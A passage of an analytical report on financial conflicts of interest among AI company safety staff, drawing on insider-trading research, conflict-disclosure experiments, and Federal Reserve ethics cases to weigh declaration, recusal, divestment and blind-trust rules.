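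In another case, the SEC alleged that a couple living in California made about $8.5 million by trading before a drug company announced its sale in July 2016. According to the complaint, they had heard about the sale through a friend and neighbour, and used accounts in the names of relatives in China to avoid detection. Such cases show that people sometimes use relatives to conceal their dealings, but not how often, because the authorities only bring cases they discover.

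### Which relatives people trust with a secret

Many attribution rules stop at the spouse and dependent children. Records of illegal tips can test that limit, because a person who passes on inside information risks prosecution and has good reason to choose someone they trust. *Information networks* (Ahern, 2017) covers all the insider trading cases that the SEC and the Department of Justice filed between 2009 and 2013. Ahern identified 622 people, 1,139 tips and 461 pairs in which one person tipped another. The median trader gained about $72,000 per tip.

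Of the 461 pairs, 23% were relatives, 35% were friends and 35% had business ties. Some pairs had more than one connection, and 21% had no clear social relationship. The 104 family pairs divide as follows:

| Relationship | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Siblings | 25 |
| Parent and child | 20 |
| Married couples | 15 |
| In-laws | 12 |
| Dating or engaged | 7 |
| Other relatives | 9 |
| Relatives, relationship not specified | 16 |

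A rule limited to spouses would have covered 15 of the 104 family pairs, or 14%. Adding parents, children of any age and siblings would have brought the total to 60, or 58%, and adding in-laws would have brought it to 72, or 69%. These figures support the longer family lists in the SEC's rules on related persons and insiders. But even a complete family list would have missed more than three-quarters of all the pairs, because those tippers and the people they tipped were not relatives.

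A high count for siblings doesn't prove that people trust siblings more than spouses, because someone can have four siblings but only one spouse. Ahern partly dealt with this by using a large database of public records to list relatives and associates whom each tipper could have told. A brother or father was about as likely to receive a tip as an associate from outside the family. A wife, sister or in-law was less likely, and a husband was more likely. The result for husbands is based on few people, since women made up less than 10% of the sample.

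Wives may also be missing from Ahern's figures because he counted a pair when one person passed information to another, which would not normally include a trader who simply used a spouse's account. Chang, for example, did not have to tell his wife anything to trade in her name.

Ahern infers that his sample contains too many serial traders and too few people who made one small trade, because regulators are more likely to investigate large profits, repeated trades and big networks. He considers the facts in the documents reliable, partly because the Department of Justice won 85 insider trading cases and lost only one between 2009 and 2014. The study is at best indirect evidence about safety leads, because it examines whom people share inside information with, while an attribution rule concerns whose gains and losses might influence their decisions.

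### Share gifts to family foundations

The tax deduction for a gift of shares usually depends on their market value on the date of the gift, so giving shares just before their price falls saves more tax than giving them afterward. Yermack (2008), in *Deductio ad absurdum*, examined 150 gifts of at least $1 million that 89 chairmen and chief executives made to their own family foundations between mid-2003 and the end of 2005. Together, the gifts were worth about $670 million. He identified them by matching the executives' reports to the SEC with the tax returns that private foundations must file.

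On average, the share price rose by 3% more than expected in the month before the gift, peaked on the reported date and fell by 3% in the month after. Executives' gifts to other recipients were also well timed, but the fall that followed was smaller. The average gift was worth roughly $4.5 million, and Yermack puts the marginal federal tax rate of most donors at 28%. The good timing was therefore worth about

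$4.5 million × 0.03 × 0.28 = $37,800

to the donor, which is a small amount for someone who can give away $4.5 million.

Yermack considers two explanations. The executives may have used inside information to time their gifts, which would often have been lawful because insider trading law generally did not restrict gifts, even when it prohibited sales. Alternatively, some executives may have backdated their gifts, choosing the day with the highest price after the fact. This would probably be tax fraud.

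The delays in reporting are some evidence that executives backdated gifts. Under the rules at the time, an executive could wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a gift, and 54% took longer than the two days allowed for reporting a sale. In parts of the sample, the longer the executive waited to report the gift, the better its timing looked. Yermack did not find this link for gifts to other recipients. Backdating would produce such a link, but the link doesn't prove that any particular executive lied.

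Avci, Schipani and colleagues (2021), in *Insider Giving*, found similar timing among shareholders who owned more than 10% of a company but were neither officers nor directors. According to Cooley PubCo (2021), they studied 9,858 gifts, worth $50 billion, that these shareholders made between 1986 and 2020. Berman Tabacco's *Insider Giving Sparks Interest of Academics, Market Participants* reports that share prices rose by about 6% in the year before a gift and fell by about 4% in the year after.

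Avci and colleagues found substantial evidence of backdating in these gifts too, but they think leaked information explains more of the pattern. If most donors had backdated their gifts, the share price should already have fallen by the time they reported them. The Regulatory Review's *The Threat of Insider Giving* reports that the price usually had not fallen much by then, and that the donors were much better connected to executives than other large shareholders were. This evidence is circumstantial because the researchers did not observe conversations between donors and executives.

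Three of the four researchers had earlier found similar timing in executives' gifts of stock. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Dark Side of Equity Gifts by Corporate Executives* (2016) proposes that if the stock price drops in the 90 days after a gift, the donor's deduction should depend on the average price over those 90 days, so that the donor would gain little from timing the gift.

For financial disclosure, the control and holding of the shares after the gifts matter more than the gifts' timing. The executives and their families controlled the foundations in Yermack's sample as trustees. Most of these foundations held the shares for a long time rather than diversifying, and the executives could still vote them. A declaration of only the executive's own assets would have omitted the shares from the day of the gift, although the executive still controlled them and might have cared about their price.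 The executives reported the gifts to the SEC and the foundations reported them to the tax authorities, so an outsider could combine the two records, as Yermack did.

### A congresswoman's husband and xAI

Members of the US Congress may vote on laws that bind AI companies, and their public reports can reveal interests in private AI companies that no shareholder list would show. The husband of Lisa McClain, a Republican from Michigan, bought between $100,001 and $250,000 of private shares in xAI on 15 December 2025. *Newsweek* found the purchase in a periodic transaction report, according to the newsletter Securities Docket.

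McClain replied that it was a private offering and that she was "100 percent" sure no inside information was involved. If it had been, she said, "we would've bought a heck of a lot more". Her answer is reasonable, but a modest purchase is weak evidence of what the buyer knew. She also said "we" about shares her husband had bought, speaking of the purchase as one the couple had made together. Attributing a spouse's shares to the declarant rests on the same assumption.

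This case shows that a reporting rule can reach a spouse's stake in a private AI company. The public knows about the shares from an official report, so nothing in the story suggests concealment. As a single case, it cannot show how members of Congress generally invest or whether the shares affected a vote.

### From visible holdings to hidden ones

Suppose that an AI company asks 100 safety staff about their spouses' investments, and 18 of them declare a relevant holding. If *V* is the number of declared holdings and *r* is the proportion of relevant holdings that people declare, the true number is

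*N* = *V* / *r*.

If staff declare 90% of such holdings, there are 20 in total, of which two are undeclared. If they declare 30%, there are 60, of which 42 are undeclared. The 18 forms look the same in both cases, so the company cannot work out *r* from them. It needs another source, such as brokerage records.

The missing holdings may also be less important than the declared ones, because people forget small investments, or more important, because people who want to avoid a recusal have most reason to hide large ones. A company that knew only the average size of the 18 declared holdings could not tell which effect was stronger.

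The insider reports also leave out trades that insiders keep secret. Goldie and colleagues note that insiders are rarely investigated for their own illegal trades, and that those who are typically had not reported the trades on Form 4. Chang's reports would therefore have looked normal while he traded in his brother's name. The high returns on declared family purchases can't be used to estimate the returns on undeclared ones.

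Goldie and colleagues found that insiders who declared indirect trades were more likely than others to face SEC action for insider trading within the next five years. They suggest that such people may be more opportunistic in general. But only 116 of the observations in their sample involved an insider who later faced action, and the charge was often that the person had tipped someone else. At most, this result might justify checking some declarations more closely. Suspecting everyone who honestly declares a spouse's shares would be unfair and would encourage staff to declare less.

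Even visible records can mislead. Avci, Schipani and colleagues (2025) urge researchers and prosecutors to look beyond ordinary sales. In *Insider Trading by Other Means* they describe insiders who filed reports incorrectly or left out the footnotes needed to understand them. They also discuss Bernie Ebbers, the chief executive of the telephone company WorldCom, who borrowed $70 million in 2000 on terms that let him repay either the money or 3 million shares. Ignoring interest, handing over the shares was the cheaper choice whenever the price was below

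$70 million / 3 million ≈ $23.33.

He had in effect secured a minimum price for his shares without doing anything that counted as a sale, and his opportunistic selling went largely unnoticed for some time. A declaration that listed his shares but not the loan would have greatly overstated how much he could lose.

### What applies to private AI companies

AI company staff have the same lawful reasons as other people to hold assets through relatives and trusts, such as estate tax planning, so a form that covers only assets in the declarant's own name would probably miss a substantial part of what the household owns. But the figures of 18.2% and 33.2% describe trades by people at other companies, so an employer should not use them to estimate what its safety team holds.

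Those people were also more senior than most safety staff. Form 4 covers directors, officers and large shareholders. Among them, chief executives and chairs were more likely than others to trade indirectly, while general counsels, the companies' chief lawyers, were less likely to. Like general counsels, safety leads have to raise objections, but no study cited here shows whether they invest in the same way.

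The results on timing apply least to a private company. An insider at a listed company who expects bad news can try to sell first, though this is usually illegal. An OpenAI employee generally has to wait for the next organised sale, which leaves fewer chances for a well-timed trade but may make the conflict of interest worse. An employee who cannot sell before a delay can protect the value of the shares only by influencing the decision, for example by arguing that the delay should wait until after the sale.

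The results on timing apply more directly once a developer's shares trade on an exchange. Anthropic's founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, will often know about a safety decision before outside investors do. If a founder gave away $1 billion of shares a week before Anthropic announced a delay, and the price then fell by 5%, the gift would be valued at $50 million more than if the founder had made it after the announcement. There is no evidence that any founder has done this or plans to. The founders could avoid suspicion by setting the dates of their gifts long in advance. If they use donor-advised funds, outsiders will find it harder to repeat Yermack's work, because these funds do not file their own tax returns.

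People may also behave differently when they expect someone to check. The ratio of insiders' indirect trades to their direct trades fell in the months after the SEC brought more insider trading cases. Each additional case was associated with a fall of 0.006 in this ratio, which was about 0.22 over the whole sample, and the effect faded after a month. Other events could have affected both the cases and the trades, so this is only modest evidence that enforcement deters people. An AI company that never checks the declarations it collects could not rely on any such deterrent effect.

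A private developer could do its own version of the Finnish study by using its share transfer records to count how many staff shares now belong to spouses, children, trusts and foundations. It could publish the totals without naming anyone. These totals would replace guesses about equity in the developer, but not about shares in other companies.

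## Whether declaring an interest changes the decision

A complete and honest declaration could improve a safety decision in several ways. Readers might give less weight to the declarant's advice. The declarant might advise more carefully, or might give up the interest, or never acquire it, to avoid reporting it. Researchers have tested all of these effects, mostly in experiments where one person advises another for small sums of money. There is fairly good evidence that disclosure leads people to avoid conflicts of interest, but poor evidence that it protects those who receive the advice.

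### Do readers discount the advice?

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The 147 participating students were either estimators, who guessed the value of six jars, or advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and had a written suggestion from an adviser. They earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a larger error, and nothing if they missed by more than $5.

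In one group, advisers earned money on the same scale, so they wanted the guess to be accurate. In the other two, they earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. Only one of these two groups had estimators who saw a note, in large bold type, about this conflict.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
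| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the note disclosed their conflict of interest. Estimators seem to have trusted the advice less, since their guesses were about $2.50 further from the advisers' suggestions. Chance could explain that difference, and it was too small to offset the $4 rise in the suggestions. The statistical evidence is stronger for the increases in exaggeration and error than for the changes in earnings.

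The experiment had a flaw. People tended to undervalue the coins, so an inflated suggestion could accidentally bring an estimator closer to the truth. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, but even advisers with no conflict privately put them at $15.62. When the researchers measured errors against those private estimates instead of the jars' actual values, disclosure still made estimators less accurate.

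In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) then repeated the test with house prices, which people judged more accurately. Each of the 261 participants kept the same partner for four rounds, and advisers copied out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for $190,384 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and those who disclosed it suggested $255,394. Sunita Sah replicated this work in 2019. Her advisers also exaggerated more after disclosure, but she found little or no sign that estimators became less accurate or discounted the advice more. It is therefore less certain that disclosure harms estimators than that it worsens the advice, although estimators did earn less with disclosure when she combined both sets of results.

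Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment on a ferry, where a man offered more than 250 passengers $5 for answering a short survey. They could swap the money for a lottery with a lower average payout. When he made no recommendation, 8% swapped, and when he recommended the lottery, 20% did. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% took the lottery, although they trusted him less.

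When an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, people can feel pressure to follow the advice. Some don't want to cost the adviser a bonus, and some don't want to imply that the adviser is biased. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) reports six experiments on the pressure to serve an adviser's declared interest, and *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four on the fear that rejecting advice will look like distrust. The pressure falls when somebody else makes the disclosure. In one experiment, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser revealed the conflict in person, but only 52% did when a third party revealed it.

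Before he joined Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky said that he regularly opened meetings by disclosing his wife's position at the company. That was candid, but this evidence suggests that others would have found it easier to disagree with him if a compliance officer had disclosed it in a note beforehand.

Even when a third party discloses the interest, the decision may not change. In a trial with about 1,900 patients, Cleveland Clinic wrote to some of them before their appointments to tell them that their doctor had financial ties to industry of $20,000 or more. Afterwards, 57% of patients knew about their doctor's tie, but the letters affected neither their trust nor whether they kept the appointment. Sah thinks that patients wanted to keep trusting their doctors and that it is hard to look for another doctor when ill.

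Readers who can easily turn to another source may respond more to a disclosure. Chicago Booth's *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter* reports that disclosed conflicts reduce trust in economics papers by 30% on average. For a particular paper, that reduction may be too small if the author slanted the results and unfair if the author did not.

### Does the declarant behave better?

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. They may expect the audience to discount their advice and inflate it to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned, an effect known as moral licensing. A safety lead who has told a committee about their shares could feel that allowing for the bias is now the committee's job.

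Whether disclosure improves or worsens advice may depend on professional norms. In experiments with real advisers, Sah found that disclosure improved advice where the norm was to put clients first and worsened it where the norm favoured profit. The same disclosure form could therefore have opposite effects at two AI companies if staff at one regard safety as their main duty and staff at the other think mostly about the launch date.

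Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments that favoured disclosure made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, by Koch and Schmidt, advisers knew the true value within a very narrow range, and feedback often exposed suggestions outside it. In another, by Church and Kuang, bad advisers always paid a penalty if the investor asked for one. Cain and Banker are defending Cain's own earlier findings, but their objection applies well to safety decisions because test results can conflict, as they did on GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities.

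Concern for reputation might restrain an adviser even without a disclosure form. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A company's internal safety team faces no such competition, because management usually has no other team to consult.

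### Does the declarant give up the interest?

Advisers in the coin and house experiments could not refuse their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) first ran a similar test, then one in which advisers could refuse the conflict. Advisees estimated how many of 900 dots in a grid were filled, but could see only nine of the dots. Advisers knew the correct number, and advisees earned $5 if their estimate was within 10 of it.

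In the first experiment, advisers earned $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Disclosure again made their advice less accurate. On average, it was 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 dots too high with it.

In the second experiment, advisers could keep the chance of $10 for a large overestimate, which gave them a conflict of interest, or choose to earn $5 for an accurate one. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 option, compared with 33% when they had to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the proportion of accurate advisees rose from 14% to 35%. About three-quarters of the advisers who turned down the $10 option gave an ethical reason.

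A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, had similar results. Of the advisers who did not have to disclose, 39% accepted the conflict, compared with 16% of those who had to. When disclosure was optional, 24% (20 of 85) accepted the conflict, and everyone who refused it chose to say so.

Advice improved because advisers had fewer conflicts of interest. In the third experiment, those who accepted a conflict were no more honest when they had to disclose it: they exaggerated by an average of 144 dots without disclosure and 146 with it. An AI company therefore has no reason to trust someone's advice more because they have declared an interest they still hold.

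Refusing the conflict cost these advisers a few dollars, but refusing equity in OpenAI or Anthropic could cost millions. The result is more relevant to outside investments. A lead considering shares in a chip supplier can buy an index fund instead, at little expected cost, and may well do so to avoid filling in a form. Sah adds that people are more likely to refuse a conflict if they know, when deciding whether to accept it, that they will have to disclose it. A company should therefore explain its rules before someone joins or invests.

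Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. After the District of Columbia required drug companies to disclose their marketing costs, including gifts to doctors, these costs tended to fall from 2007 to 2010. Sah and Loewenstein say they cannot tell whether the doctors or the companies caused the change.

### When the whole committee owns shares

These experiments mostly pair an adviser with a stranger who wants the truth and has nothing to gain from the adviser's bias. On a safety committee at OpenAI or Anthropic, a member who hears that a colleague owns company shares probably owns some too. That member learns nothing new from the declaration and has the same financial reason to accept an optimistic reading of the safety tests.

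Other differences could make a committee better at handling a conflict than the people in the experiments. Its members are experts who can examine the test results themselves, while the estimators saw a jar for only ten seconds. Committee members also work together for years and will learn who tends to play down problems. But a junior member may find it harder to contradict a senior colleague than the ferry passengers found it to disappoint a stranger. No experiment described here tested such a committee, so it is uncertain which differences matter most.

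A shared interest is also harder to correct than individual mistakes. Suppose that each member's estimate of a risk is

estimate = true risk + shared bias + individual error.

The individual errors tend to cancel out when the committee averages its estimates, but the shared bias remains however many people join. If the true risk is 4% and owning shares makes each member's estimate one percentage point too low, the average will be about 3%. Under a rule that delays any model with a risk above 3.5%, the committee would release this one. Replacing one of five members with someone who owns no shares would raise the average only to

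(4 × 3% + 1 × 4%) / 5 = 3.2%.

The committee would need three such members to reach 3.6% and delay the model. Real committees argue rather than take averages, so one outsider might have more effect than this by persuading the others, or none by deferring to them.

Declarations of employer shares are therefore most useful to people who own none, such as Anthropic's disinterested trustees. But usually only one or two members have a stake in a supplier or competitor, so the others have no reason of their own to share the bias and can discount those members' advice.

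### Recusal

Researchers have tested recusal, divestment and blind trusts much less than disclosure. Graham and colleagues (2025), writing about biomedical research, call for more evaluation of policies other than disclosure. The argument for using these measures at AI companies therefore relies mainly on reasoning about how they work.

A recusal that covers only the formal vote comes late, after somebody has chosen the tests, decided which worrying results to rerun, written the summary and agreed a launch date. A lead with a conflict could have done all of this before recusing themselves, and could still tell colleagues informally what they prefer. Altman's recusal over Helion, as he described it, likewise left him free to propose the deal. To have much effect, recusal has to start when the matter first arises. The lead should hand the work to someone who does not report to them and should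 stop receiving drafts. The company would lose the lead's expertise, which may be a serious problem if only a few people understand the test.

If nearly everyone has the conflict, a strict rule against taking part leaves nobody to decide. Under the "rule of necessity", US judges may hear a case in which they have an interest if no judge without one is available. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1980 in *United States v. Will*, a case about federal judges' pay. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute for federal officials has a similar exception for outside experts on government advisory committees, who may take part if the appointing official certifies in writing that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

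An AI company could require a written waiver of this kind, so that someone would at least have to explain why the company needed a particular expert. But if every committee member received one, the company would have documented the conflicts without reducing them.

Saunders suggests other protections that do not require the staff to leave. He wants independent parties to review the case for any risky decision, and the decision's benefits to exceed its harms by a wide margin in case the calculation is wrong. A ratio of 1.1 to 1 would not satisfy him, though 10 to 1 might. A wide margin would also help against bias. If shareholders unknowingly estimated the harms at half their true size, a project with an estimated ratio of 1.1 would have a true ratio of 0.55 and do more harm than good, while one with an estimated ratio of 10 would still have a true ratio of 5. But staff who badly want a release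 may also inflate the benefits until the case passes.

### Divestment and tax

Selling the shares removes the interest itself, so nobody has to police what the declarant says at meetings. But it can bring a large tax bill forward. Take the hypothetical lead with 20,000 shares worth $500 each, and suppose they cost $50 each. The gain is $9 million, and at the top federal rate of 23.8% the tax is

$9 million × 0.238 ≈ $2.1 million,

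with state tax on top. This overstates the cost of divestment, because the lead would normally owe the tax whenever they sold. It is an additional cost mainly for someone who would otherwise have given the shares to charity or left them to heirs. Staff who receive restricted stock units have less of a problem, since they pay income tax on the shares' value at delivery and owe capital gains tax only on any later rise.

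Federal officials who sell assets to remove a conflict can postpone the capital gains tax with a certificate of divestiture. The Office of Government Ethics must issue it before the sale, and the official must reinvest the proceeds within 60 days in US Treasury securities or diversified funds. The official owes the tax on the original gain when they sell the new investment. Spouses and dependent children can qualify too, but staff at private companies cannot. A safety lead at an AI company who sells to remove a conflict pays the same tax as on any other sale, and only Congress could change that.

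A lead who holds private shares may have no permitted buyer until the next organised sale. The employer could solve this by exchanging the shares for a promise of a fixed payment at a later date. If the lead accepted $10 million for the 20,000 shares on these terms, a 3% fall in the price would no longer cost them anything. They would still depend on the company's ability to pay, and other shareholders might object if the price fell just after the exchange.

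Anthropic's staff can now sell their shares on a stock market, but a safety lead often knows about test results that investors do not, and selling with that knowledge may be illegal. US rules allow people to set up a plan for future trades at a time when they have no such information. Most employees must then wait 30 days before the first trade, and directors and officers must wait at least 90. Divestment can therefore take months even when the lead is willing.

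Some conflicts of interest would remain after the shares were sold. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), Karnofsky explained why his wife had not sold or given away all her Anthropic equity. He wrote that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, whether or not they held shares. The last reason is right about how others would see him, but it explains his incentives less well, since the couple would have much less money at risk after selling.

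### Blind trusts

A blind trust gives its owner little independence until the trustee has sold the original assets. An official who puts shares in 200 listed companies into a trust will no longer know which ones they own after two years of trading. A safety lead who puts in 20,000 shares of a private employer will still know almost exactly what the trust holds. If the company lets the trustee sell no more than 10% a year, the lead knows that at least 18,000 shares remain after the first year. The lead would also know about any shares added through new grants.

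A trustee who could sell everything at once would solve this problem, but then the lead could sell the shares and buy an index fund without needing a trust. For a single large holding, a blind trust mostly adds legal fees and an impression of independence. It is more useful for someone with many outside investments, including some in suppliers.

### Should safety staff own shares in their employer?

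In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Replying to a commenter who had suggested cash pay for people who evaluate safety, he agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He thought equity could bias employees' judgment or make them want something other than what was best for the world. He still planned to accept the equity for now, giving weight to the money he could donate and to financial security, career freedom and helping his family. He said he might divest or give it up if his role or the wider situation changed.

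His account is unusually frank, and he didn't claim that good intentions would protect him. But his plan to reconsider later relies on his own judgment, which the shares may have affected by then. A rule the company set in advance would avoid this problem.

Supporters of staff ownership argue that shares align employees with the company and give them influence. Shares do give employees a stake in the company's value, but as the earlier break-even calculation showed, a disaster affects shareholders only to the extent that it lowers the share price.

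The argument about influence depends on how much someone owns. Karnofsky could reasonably say that selling a founder's shares might affect how Anthropic was governed. A lead with 20,000 of the company's 7.58 billion ordinary shares has no comparable power, and their influence comes from their job and their colleagues' trust. If they refused shares, colleagues might see them as less committed, but might equally take their warnings more seriously.

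Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* disagreed about credibility. One wanted Carlsmith in particular to be visibly free of conflicts, because his word might matter later. Another point in the discussion was that a warning may be more convincing if it goes against the speaker's financial interest. To see how much this could matter, suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that owning shares makes a safety lead more reluctant to recommend a delay.

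| | Lead with shares | Lead without shares |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends delay when the model is dangerous | 60% | 80% |
| Recommends delay when the model is safe | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of danger after a recommendation to delay | 57% | 31% |
| Chance of danger after a recommendation to release | 4.5% | 2.7% |

The shareholder's warning is stronger evidence, but the shareholder approves 40% of the dangerous models, while the lead without shares approves only 20%. That is a serious drawback to accept for more convincing warnings. The lead without shares also delays more safe models, so a company that cared only about avoiding unnecessary delays might prefer the shareholder.

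Paying safety staff in cash would remove the interest without a tax bill or a search for buyers. Carlsmith distinguishes this proposal from asking safety staff to accept much lower pay, which could drive away strong researchers who care about both safety and money. That objection hardly applies to cash of equal value, which a large developer could afford. Paying 100 people $500,000 a year each in cash instead of shares would cost $50 million a year, less than 0.1% of the roughly $79 billion that Anthropic raised in its offering.

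But equal value is hard to define. Restricted stock units worth $500,000 at the end of 2025, when Anthropic valued its shares at $17.66, would have been worth $2.35 million at the offering price. A recruit who expected another rise like that would see $500,000 in cash as a pay cut. Staff paid in cash would also still fear dismissal, and Carlsmith points out that people may avoid making trouble to protect a salary. A guaranteed payment to safety staff who lose their jobs could reduce that fear, but would cost the company more.

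The alternative is to let staff keep their shares and give the final decision to people who own none. Those people would still rely on reports from shareholders. Cain and a colleague tested how well a warning protects people from a misleading starting point. They asked 112 students questions such as the size of the US population, then 281 million, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or 50% too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Directors who know that the safety team owns shares may likewise stay too close to its risk estimate. They would be better protected if they received the raw test results, with an independent expert to explain them, and wrote down their own estimate before reading the team's recommendation.

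## Writing and checking a rule that reaches proxies

The US Federal Reserve has spent five years on a problem much like the one an AI developer would face. Its interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), makes decisions that move asset prices, and the people who prepare those decisions own assets. In 2021 the press revealed unusual trading by several senior officials during 2020, and the presidents of the Boston and Dallas Reserve Banks announced their early retirement. *Ex-Fed Governor Kugler quit after more trading violations* (Omeokwe, 2025) reports that the Fed's inspector general later cleared both of legal wrongdoing but criticised them for undermining public confidence. The Fed then wrote strict trading rules and has had to revise them since. Its experience is useful for most of the choices below, although it does not pay its staff in its own shares.

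### Whom to cover, and when they declare

The simplest rule covers people by job title. Federal Reserve (2022) rules covered governors, Reserve Bank presidents, research directors and several other named posts, along with their spouses and minor children. That came to 61 people by September 2022. But a report by the Fed's inspector general, *The Board Can Further Enhance the Design and Effectiveness* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023), found that hundreds of others could see the most sensitive papers of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) and were outside the new policy. The FOMC (2022) policy, as reaffirmed in January 2026, now also covers staff who "regularly and materially advise" the committee's participants, and the chair can add anyone else.

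An AI developer could likewise cover everyone who takes part in a safety decision, including a biologist with a modest title and a chief executive who can overrule everybody. People would argue over borderline cases, such as an engineer who only repaired the software that ran a test. The company could settle most of these by keeping an up-to-date list of who is covered and showing it to the people on it.

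An annual declaration takes little work but soon goes out of date. A full declaration before each decision is more accurate, but if 60 people each took part in 12 decisions a year, they would fill out 720 forms and would soon be copying the last one. A company could require a full declaration once a year, an update within 30 days of any change, and a one-line confirmation before each decision that the declaration is still correct. The confirmation takes a minute, so staff can do it even when a worrying test result arrives two days before a launch.

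### Thresholds and the length of the form

Suppose two safety leads each own $50,000 of shares in the same chip maker. The shares are a quarter of the first lead's total wealth of $200,000 and 0.25% of the second lead's $20 million. A threshold based on wealth would reflect the first lead's much stronger reason to care about the shares' value. But it would require everyone to reveal their total wealth, and it would let the richest people omit the largest holdings. A threshold of 1% of wealth would have excluded Altman's stake in Cerebras, a major OpenAI supplier, because it was about 0.12% of the total in the court exhibit.

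A dollar threshold is therefore better for deciding what people must declare. Wealth can be considered later, when someone decides whether a declared interest requires recusal. The threshold should apply to the household's total in each company, because otherwise a household could hold $9,000 in each of four accounts without reaching a $10,000 threshold. Shares in private companies should be declared whatever their value, since that value is a guess that can be badly out of date.

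Low thresholds also have a drawback, because they produce forms that people don't read properly. Derby (2026), in *Lastest Fed financial disclosures an exercise in contrasts*, writes that one Fed governor reported a hotel stay worth just under $800 that she had won as a "game night" prize. Another reported between $201 and $1,000 for a book he had written. Meanwhile Kevin Warsh, the new chairman, had listed more than $100 million in assets but declined to describe much of it fully.

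An AI company can shorten the form by asking only about relevant companies, such as competitors, suppliers and outside evaluators. The compliance office could circulate a list of them. Someone with 200 stocks might then have six entries. However, the list will not include a start-up until somebody at the AI company thinks of dealing with it.

### Looking inside funds and companies

Warsh's Fed nomination in 2026 severely tested look-through, the requirement to declare what a fund or company owns as well as its name. His 69-page disclosure included two investments of more than $50 million each in one fund, Juggernaut, according to Kitco's *Fed nominee Warsh files financial disclosures suggesting assets worth over $100 million* (2026). He did not name the fund's investments because he had signed confidentiality agreements. According to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, he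 withheld the contents of more than sixty entities on such grounds. Warren (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the Senate and the public needed to know the actual assets to be sure that none caused a conflict.

Ethics officials dealt with this by requiring Warsh to sell. In the agreement between Croston and Warsh (2026), he promised to sell his interest in Juggernaut before taking office and most of the other unnamed holdings within 90 days of his confirmation. Until he sold them, he would stay out of any matter that he knew would affect them. In effect, he had to name the investments or sell them.

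This would be harsh on a safety lead with $100,000 in a friend's venture fund, because such funds often restrict sales and the lead might have to accept a low price. A milder option is for the compliance office to send the fund's manager a list of relevant companies and ask which ones the fund has a stake in, so that the manager reveals nothing about the rest of the portfolio. If the manager refused, the office could treat the fund as a relevant interest and keep the lead away from decisions it might affect. A personal company or family office is different because the people who control it can normally find out and report what it owns.

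### Transfers in the past year

Warsh announced in late May that he had sold most of the holdings. Derby reports that government rules do not require officials to name the buyer, that the Fed would not do so, and that Senator Warren pressed Warsh to identify the buyer. The buyer's identity can matter because a friend might intend to sell the assets back later, or a company with business before the official might have overpaid. There is no evidence that either happened here, but no one can check from the public record.

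A look-back period would require declarants to report what they sold or gave away in, say, the previous 12 months. They would also name the recipient of each gift or private sale, but not the buyer of shares sold on a stock exchange, because the seller doesn't learn who that is. Private buyers may object to being named, and a declarant who plans ahead can transfer assets before the period begins. If the rule covers spouses, a gift to a spouse stays on the form, so the period matters mainly for transfers to friends, adult relatives and companies the declarant doesn't control. Warsh also promised that he, his wife and any minor children would not buy back the assets without consulting ethics officials, which makes it harder to transfer them to a friend temporarily.

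### What a declarant must ask relatives

The case of former Fed governor Adriana Kugler shows how much depends on whether a declarant must ask relatives about their holdings. In October 2024 she reported that her husband had bought Apple shares three times and shares in the restaurant chain Cava once, all against the Fed's rules. According to Banking Dive, she said that he had acted without her knowledge, and that she told ethics officials and began to sell the shares as soon as she found out. The Fed's ethics official accepted her explanation.

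Documents released in November 2025, after Kugler had resigned, showed further forbidden trades in 2024, some of them close to interest-rate meetings. A footnote attributed some trading to her husband and again said she had not known about it. Omeokwe reports that ethics officials refused to certify the disclosure and referred the matter to the inspector general, who opened an investigation. Kugler declined to comment. Whether a rule that covers only what a declarant knows would apply to her husband's trades depends on what she knew, which the documents do not establish.

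A duty to ask a spouse once a year removes most of this uncertainty. It takes one conversation, though a purchase in January might still go unreported until December. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, goes further. Its rule *3210. Accounts At Other Broker-Dealers and Financial Institutions* presumes that an account is the employee's own if it belongs to their spouse, or to a child who lives with them or depends on them for money. Employees can rebut this presumption by showing that they neither benefit from the account nor control it. Other relatives' accounts count only if the employee controls them.

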